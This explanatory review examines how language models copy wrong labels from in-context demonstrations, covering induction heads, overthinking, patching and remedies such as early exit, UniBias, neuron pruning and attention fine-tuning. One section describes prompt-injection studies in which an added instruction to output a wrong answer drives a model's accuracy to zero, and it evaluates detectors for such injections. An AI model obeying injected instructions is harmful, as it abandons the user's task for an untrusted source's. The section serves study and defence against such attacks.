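
Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition. Two of the heads almost stopped attending to it but still attended to the intact repetitions. Some induction heads can therefore ignore unhelpful parts of a prompt. But the study describes the attention of a handful of heads in one model and doesn't measure their effect on the model's predictions.

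Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in the follow-up, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*. They used sequences in which the same token has different successors in different contexts. One natural-language example mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, then mentions the Alamo again and ends in "San". An induction head in a late layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in an early layer attended about equally to both.

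The late heads depend on earlier ones for this ability. When Saanum and colleagues zeroed a previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors of the current token but lost almost all preference for those from the correct context. Zeroing all induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance on these sequences, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

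This selectivity is unlikely to protect a model from a wrong demonstration. The heads select between continuations based on the preceding context. The scrambled line is easy to exclude because the words before each token no longer match. In "4 ? 5 = 20", only the answer is wrong. Everything before it has the same form as in the correct examples, so the heads have no basis for treating it differently.

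### Eight demonstrations with the same label

Liu studied prompts in which every demonstration has the same label, for example eight descriptions of animals that all end in "cat". The query then describes a dog. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had correct labels of both kinds. The three models tested on all four tasks showed similar results with sentiment, temperature and size.

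With four possible labels instead of two, accuracy fell to 0% in three models. Liu contrasts this with random labels, which left the same models at roughly 45% to 73% accuracy.

Prompts with identical labels can cause the error without a false induction head. If every label is "cat", a head that attends equally to all labels promotes only "cat", whereas in a permuted prompt it wouldn't favour any label. Heads don't need to match classes, so many more of them can contribute to the error. It's also debatable whether "cat" is an error, since eight examples with the same label are reasonable evidence that the expected answer is always "cat".

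Two further results fit simple copying with a preference for recent labels. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. A correct "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

The low accuracies also partly reflect how Liu scored the answers. Unlike Halawi and colleagues' calibrated accuracies, his main results aren't corrected for a constant preference for one label, so a model that can still tell dogs from cats but strongly favours "cat" scores 0%. When he corrected for this bias in Pythia-1B, accuracy on the animal task rose from 0% to 60%. Liu counts the remaining 40 points as a failure that calibration can't fix. But in one of his comparisons, the same model scored only 56% on this task when the examples included both labels and all were correct, so a constant preference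 for "cat" could account for much of its drop in accuracy.

The gap also depends on the prompt's format. Two instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when given the prompts as plain text. For one of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, putting the same material in its chat format reduced the gap to 18 points.

### Whether the middle layers have the right answer

Liu used the logit lens to look for overthinking in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, the lens favoured "dog" for nearly every dog description, even when all the demonstrations were labelled "cat". By layer 14, accuracy dropped to 0%. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

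The drop in the later layers is clear, but the evidence for a correct answer in the middle layers is weaker. Liu's accuracy measure includes only queries about dogs. If the lens favoured "dog" in the middle layers for every input, including descriptions of cats, the score would still be 100%. Liu points out that a bias in the lens can't explain the difference between the two kinds of prompt, because both use the same lens. This argument applies to the later layers, where the two conditions diverge widely, but not to layers 9 to 11, where both are near 100%. Scoring cat descriptions at layers 9 to 11 would show whether the model distinguishes the two animals there.

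Accuracy also fell in the later layers when the prompt had correct labels of both kinds, from about 100% to 49%. So roughly half of the decline occurs without misleading labels. Halawi and colleagues also found some overthinking with correct demonstrations, though it was slight in GPT-J.

### Patching helps, but zeroing does not

To find the components responsible, Liu patched attention outputs in Pythia-1B. He ran the model on a prompt whose labels were all "cat" and replaced the outputs of the attention layers at the final position with those from a matched prompt that had correct labels of both kinds. He then measured

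recovery = (P_patched − P_all-cat) / (P_correct − P_all-cat),

where P is the probability of "dog". Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 raised this probability from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the prompt with correct labels. The recovery was 98%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 112%. Across all 560 possible combinations of three layers, the average recovery was only 18%. Patching MLPs had little effect, which agrees with the finding that attention heads do most of the damage in GPT-J.

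A few heads account for most of the recovery. Patching the best single head, in layer 10, gave 17% recovery. Patching the best four of the model's 128 heads together gave 88%, and patching eight went past full recovery, to 130%.

However, zeroing the heads that most strongly promoted "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero and reduced accuracy on prompts with correct labels. In GPT-J, by contrast, zeroing five heads raised accuracy with permuted labels by about 8 points on average.

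Liu attributes the difference between patching and zeroing to self-repair. This is plausible, especially because any head that attends to labels can copy "cat" from these prompts. A simpler possibility is that both methods remove a head's "cat" signal, but patching also inserts an output from a prompt that contains "dog" labels, which may promote "dog". The 98% recovery therefore shows that these layers can carry the right answer when the prompt supplies it, but not that they cause the wrong one. Mean ablation would help separate these two effects of patching.

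The location of the effect also differs. In Pythia-1B, layer 7 of 16, near the middle of the network, contributed most and appeared in all ten of the best combinations of layers. The false induction heads in GPT-J become common only around and after its critical layer. Copying a label that every demonstration shares doesn't require the model to represent the query's class, so it could plausibly happen earlier.

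### Varied nonsense labels

Liu bases his strongest claim against false induction heads on prompts with nonsense labels. When all eight demonstrations had the label "foo", the four models he tested gave "foo" a probability above 92%. He then drew the labels from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Together, these five labels received 42% to 67% of the probability, about 8% to 13% each, while "dog" received less than 0.2%.

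Liu argues that false induction heads can't explain this, because they copy one particular label and these prompts have no single label to copy. He thinks the model treats the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of permitted answers. He calls this a stronger phenomenon than overthinking.

The argument is wrong about what an attention head can do. A head's output is a weighted sum, so a head that spreads its attention over eight labels can promote all five words at once. A single such head would produce roughly the pattern Liu found, with more probability for labels that occur more often or more recently. Halawi and colleagues also allow for heads that attend to more than one label, since their prefix-matching score adds up the attention to every label that follows an input of the query's class. These labels are identical in a permuted prompt only because the researchers constructed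 it that way.

Liu is right in the narrower sense that class sensitivity can't explain the result. He assigned the nonsense labels at random, so matching the query's class wouldn't make a head copy one label more than another. But the alternative is a less selective kind of copying, which doesn't require a more powerful mechanism.

His own data also conflict with the idea that the labels shown act as a complete list of possible answers. In the experiment with four labels, he left out "dog" and used only "cat", "bird" and "fish" in the demonstrations. For queries about dogs, Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 0.35 and Qwen3-8B gave it 0.41. Only Pythia-1B came close to excluding it, at 0.04. The probabilities were higher when "dog" was among the labels, ranging from 0.33 to 0.82. So the labels shown strongly influence the answer but don't strictly limit it. Cho and colleagues similarly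 found that models sometimes give a correct label that no demonstration contains.

The probability of "dog" is low after nonsense labels, but it may have been just as low without them. In the four-label experiment, the three models gave the right animal a probability of at most 0.2% when they had no demonstrations. When a prompt hasn't used animal names as labels, the text could continue in thousands of other ways.

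Liu also writes that the effect weakened in the 2023 test with the labels "A" and "B", and takes this as confirmation that false induction heads need a coherent label to copy. But Halawi and colleagues did not measure individual heads in that test, and they still observed overthinking, although the middle layers no longer did better than chance. The letters were also coherent labels, since each class had its own letter throughout a prompt.

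Models can also give the same answer to every query when the labels are varied and consistent. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text. Replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" with "circle" and "square" made the answers independent of the query in all five architectures tested. A head that correctly matched the query's class and copied its label would not produce this result, so answers that don't depend on the query need an explanation other than false induction heads.

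### Injected instructions

A *prompt injection* is text, often from an untrusted source, that tells a model to disregard its original task and do another. Halawi and colleagues ran a preliminary test of prompt injection on GPT-NeoX with eight tasks. They added an instruction to ignore the task and output a fixed word, then computed the accuracy of each layer's prediction. Stopping at layer 20 gave better accuracy than running the whole model. In some cases, it also gave better accuracy than the whole model did when given no demonstrations.

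Injected instructions can therefore produce overthinking, at least in this one model. The result suggests that some of the harmful processing happens in later layers, as with false demonstrations. But the researchers didn't search for attention heads or remove any in this setting, so the pattern may have a different cause here.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tests whether a model's layer-by-layer predictions reveal a prompt injection. Pythia-12B answered nine sets of questions, with and without an added instruction to output a particular wrong answer. The attack was often very effective. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 0%.

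For each prompt, Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to record the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to the records from normal prompts only, then tested whether the detectors would flag injected prompts as unusual.

The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen injected prompt as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The better of the two detectors scored 1.00 after rounding on five of the nine tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. Detection was nearly perfect mostly on tasks where the attack had pushed accuracy well below chance.

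Belrose and colleagues also tried a simpler detector, which measures how unusual the model's internal state is at a single middle layer. It scored 1.00 on the same five tasks and on a sixth, where the tuned-lens detectors reached at most 0.74, so the tuned-lens results don't show that overthinking is needed to detect injections. The tuned lens clearly did better on only one task, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 0.81 against 0.57.

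Every injected prompt in this experiment contained an extra sentence that the normal prompts lacked, so a detector could detect the unusual wording rather than whether the model had been misled. Adding a harmless sentence of similar length and style to the normal prompts would test this.

An injected instruction can contain the wrong answer, as it did in the Pythia experiment, so a head could copy it. But the instruction isn't a demonstration and has no input that resembles the query, so a head that attends to labels of the query's class would have nothing to match. To test whether false induction heads contribute anyway, researchers could identify the heads using prompts with permuted labels, remove them, and measure how often the model still follows the injected instruction.

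## Using the finding to correct a model's answers

Anyone who knows a prompt's labels are wrong can correct them or delete the examples. A correction inside the model is useful when nobody has checked the labels, so it has to help when they are wrong without doing much harm when they are right. Removing five heads from GPT-J came fairly close to this. On average, the model's score rose about 8 points with permuted labels and fell 1.3 points with correct ones.

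Stopping at a middle layer is the only one of the main alternatives with reported results on permuted labels. Masking the vulnerability heads or susceptible heads that Jiao and colleagues identified helps a little when one example is wrong. The main experiments on the other methods use correct demonstrations and target related faults, so how well these methods work against false labels has to be inferred.

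### Stopping at a middle layer

*Early exit* means reading the answer from a middle layer with the logit lens and ignoring the layers after it. Based on the figures Halawi and colleagues report for GPT-J, exiting at layer 16 raises average accuracy if more than about 13% of prompts have permuted labels and the rest have correct ones. It also saves computation, since the model skips 12 of its 28 layers.

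The remedy is only partial because much of GPT-J's accuracy gap already exists at layer 16. The right layer is also hard to choose without labelled test data. Halawi and colleagues used layer 36 for GPT2-XL but layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version, so a layer chosen for one model may not suit a fine-tuned version of the same model.

Calibration requires probabilities from a whole dataset, which a user with a single query doesn't have. Without calibration, GPT-J's accuracy at earlier layers was much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline, although early exit still beat the full model on more than half of the datasets.

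Early exit fails when the model reaches its answer late. In Jiao and colleagues' operator-induction prompts, neither rule shows up in the logit lens until the late layers, so stopping before then would avoid the wrong rule but also lose the right one. In off-by-one addition, stopping before the heads that add 1 would presumably restore the ordinary sum, even if the user wanted the altered one.

Early exit did no better than guessing on the film-review test with the labels "A" and "B", which also suggests that a user who defines labels in the prompt may need the layers that early exit discards.

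### Masking components that always favour one label

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a different source of error, namely components that favour the same label whatever the input. They examined attention heads and the vectors whose weighted sum is an MLP's output. These vectors are fixed after training and the input determines only their weights, so each vector can be treated as a separate component.

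They used the logit lens to find how much each component adds to the logit of each label, and masked a component if it met three conditions:

- It adds a lot to the label words in total.
- It favours some labels over others.
- Its contribution hardly changes from one input to the next.

For example, a head that adds 2 to the logit of "positive" for every review would meet all three conditions. A head that adds 2 to "positive" for favourable reviews and 2 to "negative" for unfavourable ones would fail the last condition, so it would stay in the model.

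Zhou and colleagues searched many combinations of thresholds, using 20 labelled examples per class, and kept the one that left the average label logits most evenly balanced. About twice as many unlabelled examples can replace the labelled ones. After this search, the method adds no computation when the model answers.

With one demonstration per class, masking raised average accuracy over twelve datasets from 67.1% to 70.5% in Llama-2 7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% in Llama-2 13B. The best calibration methods reached 68.7% and 73.1%. Masking also made accuracy less dependent on the wording of the prompt and the choice and order of examples. Changing these moved Llama-2 7B's accuracy by 8% to 26% before masking and by less than 4% afterwards.

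These gains probably don't carry over to permuted labels, because the method is designed to keep heads that respond to the query. Zhou and colleagues compare two heads in layer 16 of Llama-2 7B. The one they class as biased always attends most to the last demonstration. The one they class as unbiased generally attends more to the demonstration whose label is right for the query, and its attention pattern alone was enough to classify 35 of 40 reviews correctly.

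The second head behaves much like a false induction head would on a prompt with correct labels. If it matches reviews by class, swapping the labels would make it attend to the wrong word just as reliably. UniBias would still keep it because its output would vary with the review.

### Pruning neurons that cause copying errors

Models also copy answers from demonstrations that contain no mistakes. Here the task is to count vowels:

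```
banana -> 3
education -> 5
kitten ->
```

The right answer is 2. Answering 3 or 5 would be a copying error, which *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) defines as a wrong answer that appears among the demonstrations' answers. Ali and colleagues posted the first version in October 2024, and the models they tested are mostly from that period or earlier, with at most 8 billion parameters.

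They looked for individual neurons that push a model towards such errors. The search has four steps:

1. Generate 400 vowel-counting prompts with two demonstrations each, in which the right answer never appears, and set 100 aside for validation.
2. When the model copies, measure the difference between the probability of a copied answer and that of the right one.
3. Raise a neuron's weights from zero to their normal values in 20 steps, and add up how strongly the difference responds at each step. This method, *integrated gradients*, gives the neuron a score for its part in the error.
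4. Set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. The validation prompts determine which layer to prune and what share of its neurons to remove, from 1% to 10%.

Pruning the same neurons also affected other tasks. With one demonstration, it raised GPT2-Small's accuracy at capitalizing letters from 24% to 53%, compared with 34% after pruning random neurons. With four demonstrations, accuracy was 100% either way. Llama-3-8B gained between 0 and 3 points on six categories of a benchmark for learning from context. The improvement persisted with up to 64 demonstrations but shrank.

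Ali and colleagues describe the side effects as minimal, and most of their measurements support this. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge changed by no more than about 0.3 points. However, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 12%, from 5.18 to 5.82. The rise was under 2% in most of the other models.

In a further check, Llama-3.1-Instruct had to find stated facts in long texts. Its average score fell only from 98.4% to 98.2% after pruning, so the ability to copy from a prompt stays largely intact. That is good for users, but it makes the method less likely to stop a head from copying "sport".

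The pruned neurons are also in a different place from the false induction heads. The pruned layer is the first one in five of the ten models for which the paper lists it. These neurons might influence the late heads, but they can't be the same mechanism.

Pruning could even make permuted labels more harmful. Ali and colleagues found evidence that pruning helps a model represent the task shown in the demonstrations. In a permuted prompt, that task is the false relabelling, and a model that represents it better might also follow it more closely.

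### Training heads to attend to the right labels

*Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (Cho, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning (ABFT), which changes what heads attend to instead of removing them. ABFT trains only the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. During training, it scores the attention directly and ignores the model's answer.

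For each training prompt, the method first picks out the heads that put enough of their attention on labels. With k demonstrations and n tokens in the prompt, the threshold is k / (k + log n). With four demonstrations and 100 tokens, a head qualifies if more than about 46% of its attention goes to labels. The loss for each qualifying head is

L = A · Σ_wrong a_i + B · Σ_right (1 − a_i).

Here a_i is the head's attention to the i-th label, and "right" labels are those that match the query's true label. A starts at 0.5 and B at 1. If a head puts 0.20 of its attention on each of two wrong labels and 0.10 on each of two right ones, its loss is 0.5 × 0.40 + 1.80 = 2.0. Swapping the 0.20 and 0.10 lowers the loss to 1.7, so training moves attention towards the right labels.

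Both terms are necessary. Used alone, the penalty for wrong labels tends to spread a head's attention out until it no longer qualifies, and the reward turns more and more heads into label-attending ones. In Llama-3-8B, training with either term alone lowered average accuracy. Cho and colleagues therefore adjust A during training to keep the number of qualifying heads steady.

The correction raised average accuracy in all nine models tested, which ranged from 0.8 to 56 billion parameters. The tests used eight classification datasets and 512 training prompts with four demonstrations each. Average accuracy rose from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 50.1% to 67.7% in GPT2-XL. The smallest gain, about 2 points, was in a 33-billion-parameter model.

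The main drawback is the effect on other tasks. The next table compares ABFT with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on the model's answers. It gives percent accuracy for models compressed to 4 bits.

| Model | Before training | ABFT, same task | ABFT, other tasks | Ordinary, same task | Ordinary, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 66.0 | 72.5 | 64.3 | 78.3 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 15B | 72.6 | 78.2 | 67.2 | 78.3 | 63.6 |
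| Qwen2.5, 33B | 75.3 | 79.6 | 65.0 | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3, 56B | 71.0 | 79.5 | 67.3 | 82.8 | 64.9 |

After ABFT, Qwen2.5 lost about 10 points on tasks it wasn't trained on, though Cho and colleagues call the method harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning does more damage and takes more than twice as long, but it gains more on the trained task.

It is unclear how a model trained with ABFT would handle a prompt with permuted labels. When the demonstrations are correct, a head can find the right labels by attending either to labels that follow inputs of the query's class or to label words that fit the query itself. Both give the same attention and the same loss, so training doesn't favour either.

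With permuted labels, the two strategies lead heads to attend to different labels. For "beet", a head that learned the first strategy would attend to "sport" more strongly than before, making it a better false induction head. A head that learned the second would attend to "plant/vegetable" in the lines about horses and rabbits, which would help the model avoid the error.

One of the paper's tests bears on this question but doesn't settle it. Cho and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the question dataset TREC, then removed every demonstration of the query's class. Accuracy rose from 13.5% before training to 68.7% after it, and the label-attending heads nearly stopped attending to labels. But the remaining demonstrations were correct, so the heads would have had nothing to attend to under either strategy. Running the trained model on permuted labels would be easy and informative.

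### Errors and deliberate redefinitions

Even with a method that reliably stopped a model from copying false labels, deciding when to use it would be a harder problem, because a user may have chosen the labels deliberately. Suppose a teacher runs a memory game in which vegetables are called "sport", sports are called "animal" and animals are called "plant/vegetable". If the teacher gives a model examples of the game and then asks about "beet", the prompt can be identical to the permuted prompt from before, but the right answer is now "sport". Because the tokens are identical, every head receives the same input and produces the same output in both cases. An intervention that changes the answer to "plant/vegetable" would help a user who mislabeled the examples by accident, but it would give the teacher the wrong answer.

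When Gao and Gao swapped the names of two classes, the demonstrations influenced Qwen3-4B only slightly more than the ordinary meaning of the words did. Reducing the demonstrations' influence by about 12%, and changing nothing else, would tip the model's average preference towards the ordinary name. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user meant.

The model has no such fallback when the labels have no ordinary meaning. If the teacher called vegetables "foo", weakening the heads that retrieve "foo" would bring the model closer to guessing.

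An instruction can resolve the ambiguity. The prompts that Halawi and colleagues used for this toy task begin with an instruction to classify each object in its category, which makes "sport" an error. The teacher could instead explain the game, which would make "sport" the right answer. But removing a head affects the model's answers under either instruction. A better remedy would weaken copying only when the rest of the prompt suggests that the labels are wrong.

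### Detecting wrong demonstrations first

One way to be selective is to intervene only when there are signs that the demonstrations are misleading the model. Jiao and colleagues suggest that their findings could help detect this, but they don't build a detector. The closest working example is the tuned-lens detector for prompt injection, which Halawi and colleagues cite as an extension of their work. It flags prompts whose layer-by-layer predictions look unusual. The teacher's game might well look unusual too, so a detector of this kind could flag intended redefinitions as well as errors.

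A simpler check would be to have the model label each demonstration's input without seeing any demonstrations, and compare its answers with the labels in the prompt. One disagreement in eight would suggest a slip, but disagreement on all eight, with the same swap each time, would be much harder to interpret. Halawi and colleagues point out that people often make consistent mistakes, as when a new programmer always uses the wrong name for a method. But a company with its own code library might use that same name on purpose. Asking the user would then be safer than altering the model's answer.

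The check also requires a model that can do the task unaided, which rules out tasks such as operator induction. Even a perfect detector of wrong labels would miss some harmful examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) changed the inputs of examples and gave each new input its correct label, but some of the changed examples still lowered accuracy.
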